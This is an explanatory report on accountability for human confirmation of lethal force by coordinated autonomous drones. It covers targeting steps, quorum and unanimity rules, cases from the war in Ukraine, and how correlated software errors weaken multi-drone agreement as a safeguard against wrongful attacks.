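# Accountability for Human Confirmation of Lethal Force When Autonomous Weapons Act Together

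## What does it mean for a human to confirm an attack by several autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human action. The US Department of Defense defines it in nearly those words, and Lundgren and Wood (2026) find in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars share the same core idea. The definition covers landmines and radar-homing missiles, which have existed for decades, as well as newer drones that recognise vehicles through a camera. It excludes even an advanced drone if a distant pilot aims and fires its weapons.

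According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), it follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon that someone who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Activists cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale. Anews also notes that public information often does not establish how far a person took part in a particular attack.

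One proposed safeguard is human confirmation, under which an attack proceeds only if a person gives positive approval before the engagement. Silence does not count as approval. An engagement is the use of force by one or more units against one target.

In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. According to an unofficial UN transcript, its chair stated for the record that what matters is what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that can attack by itself is still an autonomous weapon when its owner has set it to wait for human confirmation, because confirmation is a way of using the weapon and somebody can change the setting.

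Suppose five drones are searching a road for a mobile missile launcher. All five carry cameras, and drones 4 and 5 also carry warheads. One operator supervises them from a distance.

### The steps of an attack

Armed forces break an attack into steps. One common list is find, fix (identify and locate), track, target (select what to strike), engage (strike) and assess (check the result). On the road, drone 1's camera detects a long vehicle under some trees. Software compares its shape with stored examples of launchers and marks its position. Drone 2 keeps the vehicle in view as it pulls away. Then a person or a program decides that this vehicle, and not the lorry behind it, is the target. Drone 4 dives on it, and drone 3 films the wreck.

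Software can now do most of this work between launch and impact. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes two weapons already in service. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a mode in which it learns before the strike what types of target look like, then matches them against the view from its own camera. Both weapons are destroyed in the strike, so another sensor or a person has to inspect the damage.

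People still do much of the selecting, but they do it earlier. Before a Harpy flies, they have decided that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how confident a match must be. They leave the choice of the individual object to the machine. Sari's example fits the five drones well. Deciding in advance that missile launchers are military objectives does not settle whether the object on camera is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

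So asking whether a weapon as a whole is autonomous is of little use. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) separate four functions (mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering). In their examples, precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves but people do the targeting, while the Samsung SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun, detects targets through motion sensors but its triggering is not autonomous. Lundgren and Wood add that the order in which the person and the software act also matters. They find software that tracks a target a person has already identified much less troubling than software that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. In the second case the person starts from the machine's finding, and anyone asked to confirm an attack by a group of weapons is in roughly the same position.

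### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from control engineering. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons into three kinds. A human-in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) compares the first kind to a pistol, which does nothing until somebody pulls the trigger, and the second to a car on cruise control, which holds its speed while the driver remains free to brake.

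These terms are hard to apply. If a sentry gun shoots at anything moving in a zone but the commander can switch it off, one could argue that a human is on the loop. *Warfare* rejects that argument because the gun both selects and engages targets, and because a person's ability to watch and react is poor compared with the machine's. Human Rights Watch likewise counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the operator might as well be absent. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* matches "out of the loop" with the Pentagon's autonomous weapon and "on the loop" with its human-supervised one. But Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic IHRC (2013) point out that the Pentagon's term for autonomous weapons also covers supervised ones.

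DiNapoli (2026) acknowledges in *The End of the Loop* that the picture of a human "in the loop" expresses simply how human activity relates to an automated process. For accountability, though, it shows where the person is in the process but omits the most important fact, which is what the person approved. An operator who presses a key at nine o'clock to permit attacks on any launcher until noon has certainly given a command, and someone who read "in the loop" carelessly could apply it to her for every strike that morning.

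### What the operator approves

An approval can have four quite different objects. The table sets them out for the five drones.

| Object of the approval | On the road | What picks out the vehicle | Does a human confirm the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named target | "Attack this vehicle, the one on my screen" | The operator | Yes |
| A class of targets in an area and period | "Attack any missile launcher on this road before noon" | Software | No |
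| A whole mission | "Stop launchers from using this road" | Software, which also settles the means and the order | No |
| Nothing, unless the operator uses a veto | Drone 4 signals an attack and carries it out after twenty seconds if nobody objects | Software | No |

"Named" here means singled out. The operator must be presented with one particular object and approve it, but she need not know who is driving. In area authorisation, the operator approves a class of targets within a stated place and time without approving each one.

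Approving a specific target can look similar to approving a category of targets. An operator who can already see one launcher and permits attacks on "any launcher on this stretch for the next ten minutes" has nearly specified that launcher. But if a second launcher arrives in the eighth minute, the software may attack it even though no person has considered it. The chair of the UN group drew much the same distinction. He explained that a specific group of targets is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they identified, and not a category from which the system chooses. An operator therefore confirms three targets when she points to three parked launchers and approves an attack on each, but she doesn't confirm any target when she approves attacks on "launchers" in general.

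This matters legally because, on Sari's reading, the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack. Someone who chooses the target beforehand can finish verifying it before launch. With area authorisation, some verification must happen after launch, because there is not yet a specific target to check. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC instead holds that whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make will be lawful. Even on the ICRC's view, the person has assessed a range of possible strikes, and nobody has confirmed the particular strike that occurs.

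Approval of a mission is broader still, and is easily mistaken for confirmation. Aegis, an American naval air-defence system, is an example. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, reports that commanders write a doctrine for each new mission, limiting how the system may act in given situations, and that a person must insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Inserting the key is a positive human act, but it does not identify a target.

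If an operator does nothing, perhaps because the link has dropped or she is still deciding, an attack that needs her confirmation stops, while one she can only veto goes ahead. A veto can still feel much like confirmation to her, because either way she watches the same vehicle on the same screen and has what Human Rights Watch and IHRC call the power to intervene and terminate.

A person can confirm a target without considering it. The US delegation to the UN talks said, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh reproduce, that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. Whether the operator really decides is a separate question from what the approval covers, and no one can investigate whether the operator really decided until it is clear what the approval covered.

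### Traceability, accountability and responsibility

Traceability means being able to follow an engagement back to the human decision, the information and the rules behind it. If one drone in a group destroys a vehicle, the attack is traceable if an investigator can retrieve the operator's approval, the picture she saw and the confidence level the software required. Traceability is a property of the equipment and its records, not a judgment about who is to blame.

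Accountability is the duty of a person or state to explain a decision and bear its consequences. A commander who sent drones over a road full of civilian traffic is accountable when he has to justify that choice to an inquiry and accept any penalty it imposes.

Responsibility concerns who is fairly to blame. Suppose the vehicle was in fact the ice-cream van. An operator who could see children queuing beside it and approved the strike anyway is responsible for their deaths. If a fault had put an old picture of a launcher on her screen, most people would hesitate to blame her, even though the log would still show her approval. Even perfect records can therefore identify a person who approved a strike but cannot fairly be blamed for it. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that autonomous weapons will create a responsibility gap, meaning wrongful harm for which no person is fairly to blame, while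 others deny this. The draft UN text of early 2026 ruled out transferring responsibility or accountability to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed.

### What changes when the weapons act together

A group of weapons is two or more autonomous units that exchange data and coordinate an attack. Ten drones that hit a convoy at the same moment without communicating are not a group, and Verbruggen calls them a proto-swarm. She uses "swarm" for any collective that coordinates internally, including those under a central leader, but notes that many roboticists exclude the ones with leaders. The narrower sense is more useful in this report, so "swarm" here means a large group without a fixed leader. The operator steers all or part of a swarm rather than controlling each unit separately.

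A single armed drone carries both the camera that sees the target and the warhead that hits it, and the operator's approval goes to that drone. In a group, the camera and the warhead can be on different drones. Suppose drone 1 films a launcher, and drone 3 relays the picture because a hill blocks drone 1's signal. The operator approves the attack. Drone 4, which is armed and closest, receives a position and a description and flies there. Its own camera may never have shown the launcher before the approval. The operator approved an attack on an object in drone 1's picture, but drone 4 strikes whatever it matches to the description when it arrives.

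Before the strike, the launcher can drive off and a bus can stop in the same spot. If drone 4 then hits the bus, the operator's recorded approval does not cover that attack. A lone weapon has a version of this problem, since it has to keep track of the target from detection to strike. In a group, the track also has to carry over from one machine to another. If drone 4 attacks the launcher but misses, an attack by drone 5 on the same launcher is still part of one engagement, and the operator's approval may cover it if its terms allow a second attempt. If drone 5 turns to another launcher nearby, that is a new engagement and needs a new approval.

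Delegates at the UN talks had to describe functions spread out in this way. One proposal in the final session, recorded in another unofficial United Nations transcript, referred to technological components that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target. Read literally, that wording would make the five drones, including the unarmed drone 1, one autonomous weapon even if no single drone could complete an attack alone.

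The drones also need a way to combine five separate readings into one result. The designers set this composition rule in advance, and it might require every drone to classify the target as valid. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law, so matching readings are not a joint decision to attack. Five matching readings may give the operator better evidence than one, but they do not amount to her approval, and she can also confirm a target from drone 1's picture alone. A designer who wants both the drones' comparison and the operator's approval still has to choose their order. The drones can compare readings before the operator is asked, or she can approve first and the drones can check again just before the strike. Their check can still detect the bus only if it comes after her approval.

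## How does a group of autonomous weapons decide to attack?

Software on each drone scores the camera picture from 0 to 1 according to how closely it matches stored examples of launchers. Drone 1's software might give the long vehicle under the trees a score of 0.93. If the score is at or above the designers' threshold, say 0.85, the vehicle becomes a valid target for that drone. A score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean that 93 out of 100 such vehicles would be launchers, and a civilian van seen from certain angles could also match the examples quite well.

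Five drones produce five scores, which often differ because each camera views the target from a different side and distance. Suppose the scores are 0.93, 0.88, 0.91, 0.72 and 0.95. Four pass the threshold, but drone 4's does not because a tree is in the way. Whether the group attacks depends on the composition rule, which the designers wrote before the drones took off.

### Unanimity, quorum and leader

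Under a unanimity rule, the group attacks only if every drone classifies the target as valid, so a single low score, such as drone 4's, stops the attack.

A quorum rule requires a set number of passes, fewer than all. If the number is three, the four passes are enough and the group attacks. Let v₁ be 1 if drone 1's score passes and 0 if it fails, and likewise for the others. The group attacks when v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ k, where k is the number the designers chose. Setting k to 5 gives the unanimity rule, while setting it to 1 lets any single drone trigger an attack. Changing this one setting can therefore make the same software much more or less likely to attack.

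Only drones 4 and 5 on this road carry warheads. If drone 5 is out of position, drone 4 makes the attack, and the quorum rule allows it to dive on a vehicle that its own software has just rejected. Designers can prevent this by also requiring a pass from the attacking drone.

Under a leader rule, one unit decides and the others follow. The group attacks if drone 1 leads but not if drone 4 does, and the other four scores have no effect in either case. Designers could also average the scores. The average here is 0.878, which passes, so drone 4's poor match lowers the result slightly but doesn't prevent the attack.

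Every rule must also specify what happens when a drone's reading doesn't arrive. The enemy may have shot down drone 5, or a hill may be blocking its radio. If a missing reading counts as a refusal, one broken radio or effective jamming stops every attack under the unanimity rule. If the software leaves missing drones out of the count, then after four losses the last drone can attack on its own reading alone. Quorum rules have the same problem. "Three out of five" can't be met once three drones are lost, while "more than half of those still reporting" lets the last two attack if they agree, and later lets one attack alone. Under a leader rule, the designers must either name a successor or have the attack stop when the leader is lost.

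### Which computer does the counting

Under centralised control, one computer, perhaps in the operator's ground station or on one of the drones, collects the readings, applies the rule and shares the result with the group. Under decentralised control, each drone broadcasts its reading to the others and applies the rule itself.

The choice of whether to have a centre is separate from the composition rule. A ground station can apply a unanimity rule, and so can five drones with no centre. A drone that only adds up the readings is not a leader under the leader rule, because its own reading carries no extra weight. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls drone swarms "decentralized by definition". This is true of swarms in the narrow sense, but not of groups under a central leader.

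Centralised control fails when the central computer or its radio link fails. Decentralised control can survive that, but the drones may end up with different counts. Say the quorum is three passes. Drone 4 has received three and dives, while drone 5, behind the hill, has received two and keeps circling. Both have applied the rule correctly, but someone who later asks whether the group had reached its quorum will get two answers. Designers can add a second round of messages in which the drones check that their counts match before any of them attacks. This takes time and needs more radio traffic, which an enemy can jam.

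"Decentralised" can also describe how people make decisions. In *The War in Ukraine*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Rickli and Mantellassi (2024) report that Russian soldiers had to obtain senior approval for strikes, which often lost them the advantage of having drones, while Ukrainian units used theirs more flexibly. This contrast is about how senior the person approving a strike must be, and a drone whose pilot needs nobody's permission can still be entirely under that pilot's control.

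Software can also allocate weapons without choosing targets. Rickli and Mantellassi describe GIS Arta, a Ukrainian application that takes in data from drones, smartphones and rangefinders. Once a person or machine has identified a target, GIS Arta sends the fire command to the closest and most suitable weapon. It cut the time from call to firing almost tenfold. The five drones could work this way too. The operator would approve the launcher as a target, and software would assign drone 5 to attack it because drone 5 is nearer.

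### Where a person approves the target

The composition rules alone do not include human approval. The table shows how each design handles the same vehicle when drone 5 is in position to strike.

| Design | What happens on the road | Last human decision before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Drone 1 sends its picture, the operator approves, drone 5 attacks | "Attack this vehicle", once the drones have found it |
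| Unanimity rule | Drone 4's score fails, so there is no attack | Before launch: the threshold, the class of targets, the area and the period |
| Quorum rule (three of five) | Four scores pass and drone 5 attacks | Before launch: the same settings, and the number three |
| Leader rule (drone 1 leads) | Drone 1's score passes and drone 5 attacks | Before launch: the same settings, and the choice of leader |
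| Attack planned for losses | Several armed drones set off and one has to arrive | Depends on whether a planner, a pilot or software chose the target |

Designers can combine these. If the software shows the operator a target only after all five drones agree, drone 4's score keeps this vehicle off her screen. With a quorum of three, the request reaches her, and she would probably want to know that one drone disagreed. Under either rule, she can't approve a target that has been filtered out unless the designers give her a way to pick one herself.

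A leader rule can include human confirmation if a pilot flies the leading drone and picks out the vehicle to attack. The other drones then follow the pilot's choice, but each must find the same vehicle when it arrives, and nobody confirms that it has identified the right one.

*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), cites a 2007 study that concluded one person could direct at most five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. The figure today is 100. But an operator who can direct 100 drones may not be able to approve 100 targets. If each drone found one target in the same ten minutes, the operator would have six seconds for each. A force that wants large groups and approval of each target has to add operators, slow the attack or limit how many targets the group may propose.

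### Attacks planned to survive losses

In some attacks, planners send more drones than they need, accept that the defenders will destroy most of them and count the attack a success if enough get through. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a RUSI estimate that about 10% of the drones attacking Russia reach their targets when they saturate or break through the air defences. Trench Art's *Some Of Russia's Shahed Attack Drones Have Pilots Now* (2026) gives the same share for Russia's Shaheds, which are long-range, one-way drones that explode on impact.

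Both sides launch many drones because each one is unlikely to arrive. If each has a one-in-ten chance of arriving, the probability of losing all of a group of five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one arrives is 41%. Planners need 22 drones to raise that chance to 90%. This assumes that each drone's fate is independent of the others', which is optimistic, since one jammer can disrupt a whole wave.

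Such a plan resembles a quorum rule in requiring "enough" drones, but a quorum must be met before an attack starts, while a plan for losses defines what counts as success afterwards. The plan for losses doesn't determine who or what selects the target. Early Shaheds, for instance, used satellite positioning to fly to targets that people had chosen in advance, so a planner who sent thirty of them at a power station would have approved that specific target. If the same planner sent thirty drones to search a district for anything that resembled a launcher, the calculation of losses would be the same, but no person would have approved any target.

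### Three patterns from Ukraine

In *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, identifies three patterns in the war in Ukraine. In the first, a small group of drones engages only when every member has met its own targeting threshold, as under the unanimity rule. In the second, a large operation succeeds when enough of its members reach their targets, as in the attack planned for losses. In the third, a lead element coordinates and the rest follow, as under the leader rule. He gives no example of a quorum rule.

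Oktenli begins with Operation Spider's Web, which he keeps separate from all three. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine released roughly 100 small drones from wooden containers that it had smuggled close to Russian airbases in several time zones. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, and Oktenli treats the operation as a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy. RUSI counts 117 drones and calls them "partially autonomous", crediting years of work on open-source control software. Both descriptions may be true, since software can steady a drone and keep it on course while the pilot picks out the bomber. If so, a person approved each drone's target, and the operation did not involve a group of autonomous weapons by the definition used here.

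Oktenli's account of the small groups doesn't explain how a drone meeting its own threshold amounts to human confirmation. He goes from the thresholds to "a clear chain of individual confirmations", and then writes that the human confirmations are explicit and recorded. But software meets a threshold when one number is at least as large as another. All five drones could meet theirs while their operator was asleep, and the log would contain five passes and no human approval.

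He may instead mean that a pilot flew each drone. The "threshold" could then be each pilot's own standard of certainty, and five pilots would each have confirmed the target, which would give him his chain of human confirmations. But then the drones would not be autonomous weapons, and we could learn nothing from the example about how autonomous weapons combine their readings.

For this pattern, Oktenli cites work by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy on lessons learned from Ukrainian small-unit teams early in the war. The study by Rickli and Mantellassi seems the most likely source, and it fits the version with pilots better. They describe Ukrainian forces first dropping grenades from commercial drones, and later using onboard cameras to steer explosive drones into vehicles and infantry. In their pages on drones and AI, they mention no group in which every drone had to meet a threshold,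 and no record of individual confirmations. They add that "true" swarming "remains elusive for now". The technology has advanced since they wrote that in April 2024, but Oktenli's example is from earlier in the war.

For large operations, he cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, as documenting Ukraine's growing use of swarming and coordinated autonomy. He claims only that Ukraine is moving in this direction. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, supports part of this, in that software is taking on more of the work. But she writes that, as a result, one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. This suggests that software can reduce the need to use many drones against one target, which is nearly the opposite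 of the pattern he describes.

In a large attack, responsibility spreads across the whole package when software assigns the targets during the flight. He fears that it always does, but if planners gave each of fifty drones its own coordinates, an investigator can compare what each drone hit with the target the planners gave it.

The evidence for the leader pattern is the weakest. Oktenli says that RUSI analysts have often described Russian long-range strike packages in these terms. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) examine those strikes for RUSI in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, but their study cannot be his source because it came out in August, a month after his article. Its summary points to better unity of command, more agile mission planning and the mixing of cheap weapons with sophisticated ones, all of which are things that commanders and their staffs do. It does not mention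 a lead drone, although a summary can leave things out.

Other accounts don't supply one either. A Ukrainian officer, Colonel Pavlenko, told the defence publisher Janes that Russia launches a "combination attack" at least once a week. It mixes waves of Shahed-type drones with ballistic missiles and loitering munitions that relay signals for one another over mesh radios. He stressed that this is different from a swarm. A mesh network could carry a leader's orders to its followers, or it could carry a pilot's orders. Trench Art reports that some Shaheds now have pilots who use the mesh to dodge Ukrainian fire and strike back. In that case a person may be choosing the target, whereas Oktenli's concern is that followers will inherit a leader's error.

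A Ukrainian system comes closer to a leader rule. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a product that Swarmer launched in September 2025. One soldier operates three drones: a scout that locates the target and two bombers. Swarmer plans to raise the number of drones to 25. If the bombers rely on the scout's finding, they will repeat any error it makes.

It is less clear who approves the strike. TechUkraine's *How Ukraine is Using Autonomous Drone Swarms in Combat* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, presents such swarms as a step beyond human-in-the-loop operations and reports that one unit used them over a hundred times in a year. Its main evidence is that the machines choose the best moment to strike, but an operator can confirm a particular trench as the target and leave the timing to software. The ratio of one soldier to three drones doesn't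 show who approves the strike either, because the soldier might approve every target or only start the mission.

### When the place of the human decision is settled

Oktenli's broader claim holds despite the problems with his examples. Engineers and commanders choose the composition rule long before the weapons fly, and he argues that this choice also determines where the human decision occurs. After a strike, he writes, no commander can find a decision that the design did not call for. If three passing scores were enough to start an attack and the software did not require human approval, investigators will find no approval for that target unless an operator gave one anyway.

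In the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, people set all the rules for an attack in advance. *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, describes two tests of Small Diameter Bombs, guided bombs that engineers had modified to share data with each other. In December 2020, two bombs failed to engage the correct target because of software problems. In February 2021, four appeared to hit their targets. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the programme, compares the method to a quarterback calling plays in American football. A play is a behaviour that people have approved in advance, and the bombs switch it on or off when they meet preset conditions. A play could contain any composition rule. For example, "attack the radar if three bombs detect it" would be a quorum rule.

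The laboratory says that people also set the targets and rules of engagement in advance, and that the bombs are only semi-autonomous because they do not use AI to select or change targets. Whether "semi-autonomous" is a fair description depends on what "target" means in the approved list. If the list names four particular radars, a person has approved each one and the bombs only divide them up. But if it gives a type of radar, the bombs find the individual objects themselves, even if the arrangement is called a play. Project Ploughshares also warns that it is unclear how much control people will keep if the eventual aim is for the weapons to change targets based on their own sensor data.

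More recent American plans aim to design aircraft that keep a person in the decision to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cites the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. The programme builds legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the outset, on the principle that machines can do more of the sensing and coordinating while people keep the final decision to use force. This stated intention doesn't show how the aircraft would behave in combat after losing their link to the pilot.

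The same article analyses a test in Ukraine that has drawn much more attention. In mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, Ukrainian forces reportedly switched ten drones to "Terminator mode". The drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and became public in June 2026. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who links to reports in New Scientist and Ars Technica, writes that at least two soldiers died. He treats the event as established, but one man's account is not enough evidence for that.

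If the account is true, the last human decision was to choose an area and launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That is area authorisation at its broadest, with hardly any limit on the class of target. Both articles call the ten drones a swarm, but neither explains how the drones combined their readings, or whether they exchanged any once they had cut the link. If they did not, they were ten separate autonomous weapons over the same field, which Verbruggen would call a proto-swarm, and we can learn nothing about composition rules from the case.

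The test, if it happened as he says, also complicates Oktenli's claim about design time. The designers gave the drones several modes, but whoever switched this one on decided that no person would approve the targets that day. Rickli and Mantellassi describe a case in which the enemy influenced that decision. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object by itself, and Ukrainian forces reportedly used it without operator control when jamming or interference cut the link. A commander might order that a person approve each target, then lose the radio link and find that the drone is choosing targets itself.

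Oktenli partly allows for this when he asks that a legal reviewer be able to say, before a system flies, where human judgment sits "in each mode of operation". This version of the claim is better because designers fix the possible places for a human decision, while commanders, crews and jammers determine which of them a particular attack uses. Design also continues after delivery. According to Small Wars Journal, a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after a force receives it, but military institutions still assume that equipment stays as they bought it. An update could lower the quorum from three to two, or change a person's role from approving an attack to vetoing it, without any visible change to the drones.

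## Does requiring several units to agree prevent wrongful attacks?

Requiring several drones to agree is a weaker safeguard against wrongful attacks than a standard probability formula implies. Under that formula, a software update that lowers the quorum from three drones to two could make the group about twenty times as likely to attack a civilian vehicle. But the formula assumes that each drone's mistakes are independent of the others', and drones that run the same software will often make the same mistake.

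### Five drones that err independently

Suppose that each of n drones has probability p of classifying a vehicle as a valid target. The probability that exactly i of them do so is C(n,i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i drones from n. A group that needs k passes attacks when it gets k or more, so we add up these terms from i = k to i = n:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

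In an invented example, each drone wrongly accepts a civilian vehicle 5% of the time and recognises a real launcher 90% of the time. Five drones can form ten different trios, so the chance that exactly three accept a civilian vehicle is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00113. Adding the chances for four and five drones gives a 0.00116, or 0.12%, chance that at least three accept it. The same calculation with the 90% recognition rate gives the chance that the group recognises a launcher.

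| Drones that must agree | Group accepts a civilian vehicle | Group recognises a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

A single drone would accept 5% of civilian vehicles as targets. Letting any one of the five drones trigger an attack is much more dangerous to civilians. Requiring three to agree results in fewer wrongful attacks and fewer missed launchers than sending a single drone. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates wrongful attacks, but the group then misses four in ten launchers.

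On a busy road where 1,000 civilian vehicles pass for every launcher, a group with a quorum of three will attack 0.12% of the civilian vehicles, or about 1.2 for each launcher that passes, so more than half of its attacks will be wrongful. Under unanimity, it would attack roughly 1,900 launchers for every civilian vehicle. On these figures, a careful designer would probably choose unanimity and send more drones to make up for the missed launchers.

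### One mistake that all five make

A shared error is a mistake that several units make because they have the same software, data or corrupted input. Suppose somebody mislabelled a picture of a crane lorry as a launcher, and five drones all carry that picture in their library of stored examples. When a crane lorry comes down the road, all five may mistake it for a launcher, so their agreement is little better evidence than one drone's identification.

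If 1% of civilian vehicles fool all five drones at once and each drone's overall error rate stays at 5%, its error rate on the other 99% must fall to (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or about 4.04%. The drones err independently on those vehicles, so the formula applies to them as before. The group's chance of accepting a civilian vehicle is then 0.01 plus 0.99 times the formula's result.

The chance of wrongly attacking a civilian vehicle is now about 1.06% if three of the five units must agree and 1.00% if all five must. When the errors were independent, requiring all five to agree made a wrongful attack about 3,700 times less likely than requiring three. Now it prevents only about one in seventeen of the wrongful attacks that would occur with a quorum of three, and it still misses four launchers in ten. With 1,000 civilian vehicles for every launcher, the group would attack about 17 civilian vehicles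 for each launcher it hit if all five units had to agree, compared with about 11 if only three did.

Engineers who tested the drones one at a time would not notice the problem, because each would still be wrong 5% of the time. They would have to show all five drones the same vehicles and count how often the errors coincide.

Unanimity could look better than this because drones can share misses as well as false alarms, for instance when a camouflage net hides a launcher from every camera. If half of each drone's misses were common to all five, the drones would unanimously recognise about 72% of launchers instead of 59%.

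The other is that a confusing vehicle may not fool every drone. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by giving them the same image repeatedly. A formula with one fixed probability, like the one above, did not fit the results for any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A formula in which the probability varies from object to object did fit. Suppose each drone wrongly accepts 2% of ordinary vehicles but 32% of the one vehicle in ten that resembles a launcher. The average is still 5%. The quorum of three now accepts 1.9% of civilian vehicles, which is even worse than before, but unanimity accepts only 0.03%. Unanimity therefore keeps much of its advantage when some vehicles are harder to classify than others, but loses nearly all of it if those vehicles fool every drone.

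### How often programs fail together

Experiments on civilian software give some idea of which case is more realistic. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) mounted five cameras on a simulated car and ran the same detection program on all five views. With the centre camera alone, the program got 19.4% of objects wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections. It got 9.7% wrong in all five views, so adding four cameras only halved the share of objects that no view got right.

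Independent errors would have coincided far less often. The program was right in all five views for 68.7% of objects, so its error rate in any single view was at most 31.3%. Even at that rate, five independent readings would all be wrong for only 0.3% of objects.

The cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart, though, and drones on different sides of a vehicle would have more varied views. The side cameras also had to match objects as they appeared from the centre, which probably made their results look worse.

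Changing the program reduced shared errors more than moving the camera did. When Nagao and Machida ran five different detection programs on the centre picture, all five were wrong on the same 4.4% of objects. Two versions of YOLO, a family of detection programs, were both wrong on 15.1% of objects, but a pair with different designs were both wrong on only 7.1%. Buying a second drone that runs a newer version of the same software may therefore add little protection.

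A vote can give the wrong answer even when at least one program is right. The researchers also scored the combined results from 0 to 1, with deductions for both misses and false detections. The best single program scored 0.588. Combining all five gave 0.563 when any one detection was enough, 0.559 under a majority rule and 0.410 under unanimity. A majority rule with four programs scored 0.609, so adding a fifth program can make a group worse. The score doesn't isolate wrongful acceptance, the error that matters most for civilians, so we can't tell from it which rule would be safest on the road.

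*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Some errors come from the image itself, so using different software cannot remove them. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten very different programs to identify land cover in an aerial image of farmland. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. If each program had independently misclassified a third of the pixels, we would expect fewer than one pixel that all ten got wrong. In most of these shared errors, the programs mistook one type of land cover for another, which happened 14,842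 times, compared with 424 for the reverse mistake. The likely reason is that the two types reflect light in nearly the same way. If a launcher and a crane lorry look alike from above, five programs with the same kind of camera may all mistake the lorry for a launcher, while a heat sensor or a view from the side could tell them apart.

The amount of overlap varies a lot between tasks. *HiBug2* (2025) compared the kinds of pictures that programs fail on, and found an average overlap of 86% for four object detectors but only 31% for three image classifiers. These are overlaps between groups of similar pictures, not individual errors, so we can't put them into the formula. But they suggest that designers should measure the overlap for their own programs and targets, since a figure from another task could be badly wrong.

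Better software may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even with different developers and designs. The study tested language models on exam questions, so the result may not carry over to software that interprets camera images. If it does, agreement between drones could become less useful as a check even as each drone becomes more accurate.

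People who write programs separately also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write software to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Researchers recently repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and again found substantial common failure. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton showing that several versions can still be more reliable than one even when their faults are not independent. Similarly, with the invented rates above, a quorum of three cuts wrongful acceptance from a single drone's 5% to 1.06%, even with the shared error.

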